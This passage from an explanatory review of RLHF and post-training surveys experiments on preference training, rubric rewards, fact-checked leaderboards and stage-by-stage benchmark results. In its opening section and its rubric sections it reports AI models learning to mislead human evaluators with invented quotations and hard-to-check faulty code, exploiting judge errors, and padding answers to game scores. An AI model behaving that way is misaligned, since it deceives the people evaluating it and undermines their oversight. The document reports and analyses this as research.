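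### Wrong answers that are harder to detect

A sycophantic model flatters the user's view. Training might also make a model better at defending its own mistakes, because labelers reward errors they miss. Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In one, a model answered a two-choice question about a long story and argued for its choice, and in the other it wrote a program. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, then gave human evaluators 3 minutes to check each story answer or 10 minutes to check each program.

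For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on Arena votes. For programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. The table shows how people's judgments changed after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Change in answers people approved | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers people approved |
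|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the models' answers were hardly more accurate but misled people more easily, even though evaluators spent at least as much time on them. The models invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and kept their arguments consistent where the earlier versions had contradicted themselves. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test an evaluator wrote. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often.

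Fluri, Chandna and Carroll later checked the code and found serious faults in the experiment, which they describe in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. During training, the model received only the first few hundred tokens of stories that averaged about 5,000. In 86% to 88% of cases, that was too little to determine the right answer. The reward models received none of the story text. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward models couldn't check its answers, so training could only make its arguments more persuasive.

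Fluri and colleagues reran the version based on Arena votes, this time with the full stories, a newer model and reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories short again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

The rerun covered one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. The programming task had a milder form of the same fault, since about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off. The original results therefore show what can happen when neither the model nor its judge has the information needed to find the right answer, but not that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. Labelers are in a similar position when they judge a legal argument or a long program they can't check in the time available.

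Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their detector worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on their own model. One possible reason is that their model did not internally represent its programs as wrong, so the detector had nothing to find.

### Checking the facts behind the votes

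Style control can give only a rough estimate of the harm done by polished but false answers. In July 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard that checks the claims in answers. An automatic system takes a sample of battles and breaks each answer into separate claims, such as "the current president of the US is 82 years old". It skips opinions, fiction and anything else it can't check on the web. AI agents then search for evidence and give each claim a probability of being true, which Arena adjusts to match a set of carefully checked examples.

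The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a bigger gap counts as a stronger win:

factual result for A = σ((average for A − average for B) / T)

T is a constant that gives factual results about the same spread as human votes. If only one answer makes checkable claims, that answer ties when the claims are true overall and loses when they are false. A model can therefore decline to answer without losing the factual comparison, but people will usually vote against it.

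Arena then fits one rating per model to both kinds of result:

total loss = (1 − w) · loss on votes + w · loss on factual results

The standard setting for w is 25%. Suppose people prefer B to A 60% of the time, but A's claims average 0.95 and B's average 0.80. If T is 0.1, a value chosen for illustration, the factual result for A is σ(1.5), or 0.82. If every battle between them went this way, A's combined expected score would be 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.82, or about 50.4%, which would move A from 70 points behind B to about 3 points ahead.

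By launch, Arena had checked more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 battles. In ordinary chat, 87% of the claims were true. Models that people liked more were only slightly more factual, so the votes had reflected little of the difference in factual accuracy between models.

Most of the top models lost points as the weight on facts increased. OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. The older Gemini 2.5 series was still the most factual of Google's models. Preference scores rose over time at nearly every company, but only OpenAI's flagship models also became steadily more factual.

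The adjustment is optional, and the standard ranking still doesn't include it. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) warns that the checking is pedantic and may not match what is most useful to people. Averaging also gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong publication date counts as much as a wrong drug dose.

Developers could train models to exploit that average too. An answer with four true claims and one false one averages about 0.8 if the checkers judge every claim correctly. Adding five obvious truths raises the average to 0.9, although the false claim remains and the answer is longer.

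## From overall preference to written criteria

A vote for answer A doesn't show whether A was more accurate, clearer or just longer. Style control and fact-checking are attempts to work this out after people have voted. A developer can instead list in advance what a good answer needs, then grade each answer against that list, called a rubric.

Rubrics also help with work that only experts can judge. Most people can tell which explanation of the moon landing suits a six-year-old, but few can tell which of two drug doses is safe. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese-language feature about people who produce training data, reports that chatbots trained on people's ratings became good at sounding clever but stayed too unreliable for much practical use. Code was an exception because a program can test it. A program can't test a financial analysis or an advertisement in the same way, so AI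 companies pay professionals to write the standards for judging them.

### Grading one answer

An expert reads a prompt, lists the criteria for a good answer and gives each a weight. A judge model then reads an answer and marks each criterion as met or not met. The score is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

score = Σ w_j · c_j / Σ w_j

Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.

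Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give an example about a 65-kilogram man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. The task is to say how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidosis too fast can cause harm. The table applies four of the rubric's seven criteria to two invented answers. Answer A shows its calculation and recommends the full 780 mEq. Answer B gives the formula, recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but leaves out the calculation.

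| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 5 | Met | Met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | 4 | Not met | Met |
| Shows the steps leading to 780 mEq | 3 | Met | Not met |
| Score | 17 | 8/17 = 0.47 | 14/17 = 0.82 |

Someone without medical training might prefer A because it shows its calculation. The rubric favors B, and the marks show why. But A still gets nearly half the credit even though it recommends about five times the right dose. If a wrong dose makes the rest of an answer worthless, the expert has to give the dose criterion far more weight or make a correct dose a condition for any credit.

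### HealthBench

In 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of how well models handle health questions. It contains 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries helped develop it, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria, nearly 10 per conversation, and a GPT-4 model marks the answers. The leading models' average scores doubled within a year, but their worst-case scores were about a third lower than their averages. The models were also unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

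These scores are useful only if the judge model marks answers much as a physician would. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared three newer judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) with human graders on medical and science criteria. The judges scored 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. That is within the range HealthBench and a similar benchmark reported for agreement between human graders, so these judges seem to agree with people about as well as people agree with each other.

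### Rubrics as a training signal

A rubric score can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Most of this work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy generates several answers to each prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions. GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini judged the trained model's answers. In the most successful version, the judge was given the whole rubric and gave one overall mark out of 10. The resulting model scored up to 31% higher (in relative terms) on HealthBench than one trained on the same judge's marks without a rubric. A separate model trained the same way on science questions did up to 7% better than its rubric-free counterpart on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice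 science test that involves no rubrics.

The reference answers account for much of the HealthBench gain. A second experiment tested policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations kept out of training:

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
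| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer produced about two thirds of the largest gain. Rubrics written by a model worked about as well as those written by physicians, as long as the model had a reference answer.

Unlike these experiments, *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba, compares rubrics with a reward model trained on preferences. It changes only the reward and keeps the same starting policy and training data. Its judge lists the differences between two answers, writes criteria that fit those differences, and compares the answers on each criterion on a scale from −2 to 2. The reward is the weighted average of these scores.

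| Reward | Average on five tests |
|---|---|
| Preference-trained reward model | 68.4 |
| Criteria, with each answer marked separately | 69.4 |
| Criteria, with answers compared in pairs | 71.3 |

Scores rose by 10.6 points on one test, JudgeMark-v2, and by an average of about 1 point on the other four. The judge had 235 billion parameters, so some of the gain may come from its own knowledge. About two thirds of the gain came from comparing answers in pairs instead of marking them separately. Human preferences still played a part, because the team refined the judge's general principles by testing them against about 2,000 human-labeled comparisons.

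### Learning from written critiques

R-Align found that reward models that write a critique before choosing an answer can make the right choice for the wrong reasons. This happens easily when there are only two options, and training that rewards only the choice then reinforces the poor critique.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used critiques written by people to address this problem. They trained reward models on 60,000 comparisons, of which 12,000 came with a human critique. From those 12,000, a helper model learned to list the key points that a good critique of any two answers should cover. A checker then marked each point as covered, missing or wrong:

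critique score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Here m is the number of points covered correctly, u the number missing and e the number wrong. A critique that covers three points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. The reward model gets credit for its critique only if it also picks the right answer, so a plausible argument can't make up for a wrong choice.

A 4-billion-parameter reward model trained this way averaged 69.2% across seven benchmarks, compared with 65.9% for one trained only on the preferred answers in the same 60,000 comparisons. With 12 billion parameters, the averages were 70.3% and 67.4%.

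The human critiques helped mainly because the helper model could apply what it learned from them to the other 48,000 comparisons. When the team scored critiques only on the 12,000 examples with human critiques, the larger model averaged 67.4%, the same as without critique training. Reward models also improved as the team raised the number of human critiques from zero to 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000.

The reasons improved along with the choices. Adding the critique score to the reward reduced the share of the larger model's correct choices that had unreliable critiques from 25.8% to 17.1%. The team then trained a small policy against each reward model. Before this training, the policy scored 84.8% on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions. Its score fell to 83.7% with the reward model trained only on preferred answers and rose to 87.1% with EnGRICH.

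### What the list leaves out

Written criteria cover only what their writer thought of. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, using a judge that agreed with three stronger models on 92% of criteria. Those three models then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's answers. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged general quality without it.

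On 7-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The rubrics probably explain much of this, because criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. An expert can list the facts that belong in an answer, but not every false statement a model might add. In the bicarbonate example, an answer could give dangerous advice about another drug and still get full marks by meeting all four criteria.

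All these verdicts come from language models, so they don't establish which answers physicians would prefer. They are still a reason to be cautious about HealthBench, where criteria for including something carry 76.1% of the weight. A policy trained on rubrics may score higher there partly because it writes longer answers that mention more.

One remedy is to add criteria for likely mistakes, but this is hard to do well. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the model-written criteria of this kind, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. Writing the criteria after seeing the answers looks more promising. On a Chinese-language test of human preferences, Jia and colleagues' full system was right 82.3% of the time, compared with 75.5% for a version that wrote its criteria from the prompt alone.

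Poor working conditions can also make rubrics worse. 科技迷M describes a retail specialist whose job was to write requests that models would fail. After her time per task fell from 8 hours to 3.5, she began asking chatbots for help, which the data companies forbid.

### Learning to satisfy the list

Training a policy for too long on even a sound criterion can make its output worse. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained story-writing models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence. The stories kept improving on that criterion for 200 training steps, but overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined.

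The team therefore added a new criterion every 100 steps and gave the newest one half of the total weight. A frozen copy of the starting model compared the policy's answers in pairs. Three professional annotators preferred the resulting stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. On FictionBench, where GPT-5.2 is the judge, the method's parts contributed as follows:

| Training method | Win rate against the original model |
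|---|---|
| All criteria from the start, answers marked separately | 57.5% |
| The same, with some criteria dropped at random | 65.7% |
| All criteria from the start, answers compared in pairs | 69.6% |
| Criteria added gradually, answers compared in pairs | 73.9% |

Pairwise comparison made the biggest difference for stories, while adding criteria gradually mattered more for health questions. The full method raised the HealthBench score by 14.6%. The gain was 13.4% when answers were marked separately, and 8.3% when the judge also had all the criteria from the start. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can more easily mark a single answer when the criterion is concrete, such as whether it lists a treatment's side effects, and that a criterion like "has a clear plot" is easier to judge by comparing two stories.

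### When the judge is wrong

The policy also learns to exploit the judge's mistakes during training. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with GPT-4o-mini, the judge that Gunjal and colleagues had used. At regular intervals, they looked at the criteria the policy had just begun to get credit for. All three stronger models rejected 39% of these new credits at first and 65% by the end. The policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. With the stronger judge, the share of rejected credits stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score kept rising.

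The most common mistake, at 33% of cases, was to give credit when an answer met only part of a criterion that asked for several things. Splitting such criteria should prevent some of these errors. Judges also give credit for content missing from the answer. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%.

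In their remedy, the judge gives three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. Together with other changes, including automatic revision of the rubrics between training stages, this raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions, by 6 to 20 percentage points over ordinary rubric training. The gain on the hard part of HealthBench was only about 3 points.

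### Where plain comparisons remain

Experts still make overall comparisons when the work is too varied for a list of criteria to capture everything that matters. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on work from 44 occupations, such as spreadsheets, presentations and reports. Experts compare a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. In the first results, on 220 tasks, they rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time, the highest share of any model, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). The experts also had detailed rubrics, so they could consider specific requirements while still judging the work as a whole.

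Expert comparisons are slow, and a model judge is only a rough substitute. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons of this kind, or 72%. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be between about 55% and 85%.

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, and calculates Elo ratings from blind comparisons. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866 points, 9 more than Meta's Muse Wonder Full, so it should win only about 51% of decisive comparisons between them. For projects that would take weeks, the company's AA-Briefcase test combines rubrics with pairwise comparisons to assess whether a model completed the task, how good its analysis was and how well it presented the results (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

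## What RLHF adds to pre-training and instruction tuning

To find out what each stage of training contributes to a chat model's test scores, researchers save a copy of the model after each stage and run the same tests on every copy. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT in 2022, and several teams have since published stage-by-stage results for open models.

### InstructGPT against its earlier versions

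Ouyang and colleagues compared four versions of GPT-3, all with 175 billion parameters, on requests from customers whose data they had kept out of training. From worst to best, labelers ranked them as follows:

- GPT-3 as it stood after pre-training
- GPT-3 with a fixed opening text, including worked examples, in front of each request
- GPT-3 after instruction tuning on about 13,000 prompts
- InstructGPT, which had also gone through RLHF

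Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best opening text, and the team used the one that the reward model scored highest.

The table shows how often labelers preferred InstructGPT to each rival. The last column converts the win rate to a lead in Elo points.

| Rival | InstructGPT's win rate | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% | 301 |
| GPT-3 with the opening text | 71% | 156 |
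| GPT-3 after instruction tuning | 73.4% | 176 |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN | 78% | 220 |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0 | 79% | 230 |

On this scale, the opening text alone closed nearly half the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Instruction tuning closed about 125 of the 301 points, or roughly 40%, and RLHF closed the rest. This split is approximate. The same arithmetic puts the instruction-tuned model 20 points behind the version with the opening text, although labelers ranked the instruction-tuned model ahead. The win rates have margins of error of 2 to 4 points, and results against different models rarely fit perfectly on one scale.

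The instruction-tuned model also benefited from preference data, because the team used the reward model to choose which saved version to keep. In that respect, the comparison understates what the labelers' choices contributed. But RLHF used comparisons on 33,000 prompts and about twelve times as much computing power, and the experiment doesn't show how well instruction tuning would have done with the same resources.

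FLAN and T0, the last two entries in the table, are public collections of language tasks with written instructions. OpenAI tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each. Against OpenAI's own instruction-tuned model, the FLAN version won 29.8% of comparisons and the T0 version won 26.8%. For these customers, about 13,000 prompts that resembled their requests produced a better model than a million examples of tasks such as classification. How much instruction tuning helps therefore depends heavily on the examples, and so does any estimate of what RLHF adds to it.

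InstructGPT also made things up less often. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, such as summarizing a document, GPT-3 invented facts 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. These comparisons measure the combined effect of instruction tuning and RLHF.

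Instruction tuning and RLHF did give different results on a test of toxic language. The instruction-tuned model was the least toxic of all the versions, but people also liked its text least. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it wrote very short or broken passages. RLHF made the text more appealing but not less toxic.

RLHF also taught InstructGPT some of the labelers' habits. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict it. The researchers think the reward model learned to favor hedging even on easy questions because they had told labelers to reward humility.

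### What the two stages cost

Ouyang and colleagues give the computation used for each stage in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day.

| Stage | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Instruction tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| RLHF | 60 | 1.6% |

For InstructGPT, instruction tuning and RLHF together used less than 2% of the computing power of pre-training. On the requests tested, labelers preferred even the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. The two stages therefore helped more on these requests than making the model 100 times larger. The researchers concluded that further work on existing models would serve their customers better than training bigger ones.

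### Tülu 3

Tülu 3, released in 2024, was trained from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models using instruction tuning, then DPO, then RLVR. DPO is the closest of these stages to RLHF, but AI models supplied most of the comparisons it used. The results therefore show what training on comparisons adds, whether they come from people or AI models.

Lambert and colleagues published results for three model sizes. The table covers the smallest and the largest, with the score after instruction tuning and the points each later stage added or removed.

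| Skill and test | 8B: score | 8B: DPO | 8B: RLVR | 405B: score | 405B: DPO | 405B: RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 12.4 | +21.1 | +1.0 | 30.4 | +19.4 | +1.6 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 72.8 | +8.3 | +1.3 | 82.4 | +2.6 | +1.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 65.9 | +2.8 | −0.5 | 84.4 | +2.2 | +0.4 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 31.5 | +10.5 | +1.7 | 63.4 | −3.5 | +7.4 |
| Code (HumanEval) | 86.2 | −2.3 | 0.0 | 95.7 | +1.5 | −1.3 |

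DPO had by far its largest effect on chat, where the score is a length-corrected win rate from an AI judge. The same was true of the 70-billion-parameter model, whose chat score rose from 26.3 to 49.6. Its average over twelve tests rose by 3.6 points, and the chat test accounted for more than half of that gain.

Other gains were smaller and less consistent. DPO improved the small model's mathematics score but lowered the largest model's, and RLVR then more than made up the loss. Code scores hardly changed at either size, though the largest model's score of 95.7 left little room for improvement.

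### Olmo 3

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, applied the same three stages to models they had pre-trained themselves. They made Instruct models, which answer directly, and Think models, which write out long reasoning first. The table shows the longest-trained 32-billion-parameter versions, which the team released as Olmo 3.1.

| Skill and test | Instruct: score after SFT | DPO | RL | Think: score after SFT | DPO | RL |
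|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 42.2 | +27.5 | −9.9 | 69.1 | +9.5 | −9.5 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 87.7 | −0.4 | +1.5 | 83.9 | −3.3 | +13.2 |
| Instruction following (IFBench) | 29.7 | +6.6 | +3.4 | 37.0 | −2.6 | +33.7 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 79.0 | +2.9 | −1.0 | 85.3 | −0.1 | +1.2 |
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 8.2 | +15.1 | +34.6 | 66.2 | +4.5 | +7.4 |
| Code (LiveCodeBench) | 35.4 | +14.2 | +5.1 | 75.8 | +6.1 | +1.4 |

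As in Tülu 3, DPO raised the chat scores most. The final stage, reinforcement learning, then reversed part of that gain for Instruct and all of it for Think, even though it included some chat prompts with an AI judge. Reinforcement learning improved competition mathematics and Think's ability to follow precise instructions much more than DPO did.

The team also published its base model, which shows what pre-training contributed. The 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 76% on MMLU, compared with 80.9% for the finished Instruct model. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the base model scored 43.8% and the finished model 93.4%. The test formats differed, so the comparison is loose, but the model had most of its knowledge before any later training, which added much of its usable mathematical ability.

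Post-training also took a larger share of the effort than it had for InstructGPT. The team spent about 47 days on the 32-billion-parameter base model and 9 days on post-training for the first Think model, then another 21 days on reinforcement learning for the 3.1 version. DPO was the quickest stage, with a full range of settings tested in about 18 hours.

### Why comparisons can help where examples can't

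The Olmo team also tested whether DPO works only because it supplies more good answers to learn from. For each prompt, they took one answer from Qwen3 32B and one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size. They always treated the larger model's answer as the preferred one, so neither a person nor an AI judge had to choose. They then trained the same 7-billion-parameter Think model in two ways:

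| Training | Average on ten tests |
|---|---|
| None beyond instruction tuning | 70.3 |
| Further instruction tuning on the preferred answers | 64.5 |
| DPO on the preferred and rejected answers | 72.9 |

Training the model to imitate the preferred answers made it worse. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that these answers were weaker than the examples it had already learned from. The same answers helped once training contrasted them with poor ones. This fits the first section's point that imitation doesn't indicate which features of an answer matter.

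The size of the contrast between preferred and rejected answers also mattered. For the Instruct models, the team first tried a stronger AI judge and a newer set of models to write the answers, and results got worse. They think this was because nearly all the answers were good, so the two hardly differed. Adding answers from weak models and using the worst answer as the rejected one fixed the problem.

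Another experiment added DPO and RLVR to the instruction-tuned model separately and together. These are averages on the same ten tests, from one run each:

| | Without RLVR | With RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Without DPO | 70.1 | 71.9 |
| With DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 |

DPO added 2.6 points without RLVR and 2.2 points with it, so the gains from the two stages overlapped very little. A developer who can check answers automatically still benefits from training on preference comparisons first.

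Ettinger and colleagues also tested whether DPO gives the model new abilities or only makes it produce right answers it could already reach more often. They allowed up to 32 attempts at each AIME problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. If DPO only made right answers more frequent, its advantage should shrink as the number of attempts grows. The DPO model stayed ahead even at 32. The team takes this as evidence of new ability, but 32 attempts can't rule out that the earlier model would reach the same answers once in a thousand attempts.

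### Rufus-Air, with RLHF as the last stage

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a recipe from Amazon that uses reinforcement learning against a learned reward model. The team started from the base version of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, and trained it in eight stages. They put RLHF last because a policy can exploit a learned reward more easily than a check run by a program, and a late stage gives it less time to do so.

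The table gives the scores after instruction tuning, then the change at each later stage. A dash means the team did not report a before-and-after result.

| Stage | Chat (Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts) | Instruction following (IFBench) | Science knowledge (GPQA) | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Code (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning (score) | – | 57.8 | 68.2 | 90.8 | – |
| Reasoning RL | – | – | +5.3 | −2.8 | – |
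| Coding RL | – | – | – | – | +7.3 |
| Instruction-following RL | – | +14.0 | +3.2 | −1.2 | – |
| General agent | – | +1.4 (IFEval) | +3.0 | +0.5 (AIME 2026) | +2.2 |
| Coding agent | – | −0.5 (IFEval) | – | −0.2 (AIME 2026) | +2.3 |
| Search agent | – | – | – | – | – |
| RLHF | +6.0 | +0.7 | – | 0.0 | – |

AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the small changes in that column mean little. The search-agent stage improved results on web research, which the table doesn't cover.

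Instruction tuning contributed a great deal to the model's performance. Chang and colleagues used 9 million examples, many of which contained reasoning written by other models. Before any reinforcement learning, the model beat the finished version of GLM-4.5-Air from the base model's developer on AIME 2025 (90.8 to 84.2) and IFBench (57.8 to 33.6), though it trailed on GPQA (68.2 to 73.9). They don't report scores for the base model, so the total effect of instruction tuning is unknown.

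For RLHF, the team used prompts from Anthropic's 2022 HH-RLHF dataset and rewards from an 8-billion-parameter model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. They did not use the dataset's original answers or human choices in training. Leaving them out was probably better, since even the preferred answers received an average score of −4.2 from the reward model and averaged only 79 tokens.

The choice of prompts mattered a lot. When the team trained the model on all the HH-RLHF prompts, it got noticeably worse at other tasks, especially coding and following instructions. The team then removed every prompt whose original answers were missing, empty or otherwise broken, which cut the set from 112,052 prompts to 75,815, and trained the final model on the rest.

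Newer and more varied prompts from HelpSteer3 didn't solve the problem. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following declined. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, which couldn't reliably score answers to such complex prompts. They also found that prompts with many precise conditions were unsuitable for this stage. The simple HH-RLHF prompts may have worked best because the reward model could judge the answers.

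On Arena-Hard v2, the win rate against an older GPT-4 model rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The two gains are closer in Elo terms, at about 88 and 102 points, because a percentage point is harder to gain near the top of the scale.

Rufus-Air gained most of its lead over the official GLM-4.5-Air on hard prompts before RLHF. The official model scores 55.0% on these prompts, and Rufus-Air was already about 240 Elo points ahead of it when RLHF, the last stage, began. In creative writing, Rufus-Air was well behind the official model's 60.3% at that point, and RLHF closed only part of the gap. The earlier stages had mostly rewarded answers that a program or a list of requirements could check, and that kind of training does little to improve stories.

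### The case that very little tuning is needed

The superficial alignment hypothesis, named in *LIMA* (2023), holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later training teaches it which format to use when it talks to people. If so, a few good examples might be enough to bring those abilities out.

To test the idea, the LIMA team tuned Meta's LLaMA on only 1,000 prompts and answers. The prompts were varied, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. Some came from question-and-answer forums, and the team wrote others by hand. According to *OpenScholar* (2024), people rated LIMA's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and preferred GPT-4's in the rest. That gap doesn't measure what RLHF would have added to LIMA, because GPT-4 also had different pre-training.

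URIAL, another method from 2023, left the model's parameters unchanged and put a few example answers in the prompt. OpenAI's result with the opening text supports the same conclusion, as does InstructGPT's behavior in French, which made up very little of its training data. When the prompt asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 responded with more story ideas, while InstructGPT wrote the story. GPT-3 could also manage such tasks if the user worded the prompt carefully, so the later training made an existing ability easier to use.

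Later studies found that the hypothesis holds for style better than for reasoning. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tuned models on growing numbers of examples. Improvements in style and format leveled off after about 100, as the hypothesis predicts. On tasks such as mathematics, performance kept rising along a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

Here P is performance, D is the number of examples, and b determines how slowly performance improves as D grows. If b were 10, for example, doubling the examples would improve performance by about 7%. The study also found that tuning a model for reasoning helped it learn and use facts newer than its pre-training data.

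*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) extracted the part of a tuned model's behavior that amounts to restyling the text and added only that part to the base model. This was enough to make the model safe and remove toxic language. The modified model still scored below the tuned model on grade-school mathematics and TruthfulQA, so on those tests the later training had changed more than style.

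Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a model to "have" an ability. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) notes that critics, including Lambert, expect a model that already has an ability to reach its best performance after very little tuning. The study instead measures the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score using the model. The program might be a short prompt or a large set of parameter changes. In tests on SmolLM3 and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, base models could perform well, but post-trained models reached the same level with far shorter programs.

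By this measure, post-training can be both superficial and valuable. Most users type a sentence rather than search for the perfect prompt, so an ability that needs a long program is of little use to them.

Olmo 3 shows how hard it is to tell a new ability from one that was already there but difficult to reach. The Instruct model's score on AIME 2025 rose from 8.2 after instruction tuning to 57.9 at the end of training. The team had built it on the instruction-tuned Think model of the same size, which scored 66.2 when it could reason at length. Training it to answer briefly seems to have hidden much of that skill, and the later stages brought much of it back. Scores on this test also tend to rise as answers get longer.

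### When the test is also a preference

Across these experiments, preference training appears to help most on tests that are themselves preference judgments. This is the main reason it is hard to say how much RLHF adds. InstructGPT's headline results come from labelers' choices between answers, and the chat scores for Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and Rufus-Air come from AI judges asked which answer is better. Training a model to win comparisons should raise its win rate even if its answers don't become more useful in other ways.

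OpenAI addressed one version of this problem by also having labelers who had produced no training data compare InstructGPT with GPT-3. They preferred InstructGPT about as often as the labelers who had produced the data, so the model hadn't merely learned the tastes of that group. But the new labelers came from the same suppliers and answered the same kind of question, so anything that sways people in general, such as a confident tone, could have influenced both groups.

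The overlap is closer when AI models do the judging. GPT-4o labeled comparisons for Tülu 3, and another GPT-4 model judged its chat test, so judges' bias toward related models may have inflated the gain. During training, the Rufus-Air team tracked the reward model's scores on prompts from Arena-Hard, their main chat test, so the test wasn't completely separate from training either.

Tests with checkable answers avoid this problem, and scores on some of them rose too. DPO added 10.5 points on MATH for the small Tülu 3 model and 14.2 points on LiveCodeBench for Olmo 3 Instruct. In both projects, though, much of the preference data relied on stronger models to write or pick the better answers, so the training may have passed on some of those models' skill at mathematics and code. These gains show that comparisons are a good way to train a model, but not how much it would have learned from ordinary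 people's preferences.

The effects are easier to separate in Rufus-Air because RLHF came after stages that had already trained the checkable skills. Its chat scores rose, while its AIME 2025 score stayed level and its IFBench score rose by less than a point. RLHF may have improved only what the judge happened to like, or it may have improved clarity, tone and storytelling, which AIME and IFBench don't measure. To tell which, researchers would need a measure of usefulness that doesn't rely on preferences, such as whether people can answer questions about a subject after reading an explanation of it.

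## What RLHF does not add, and what it costs

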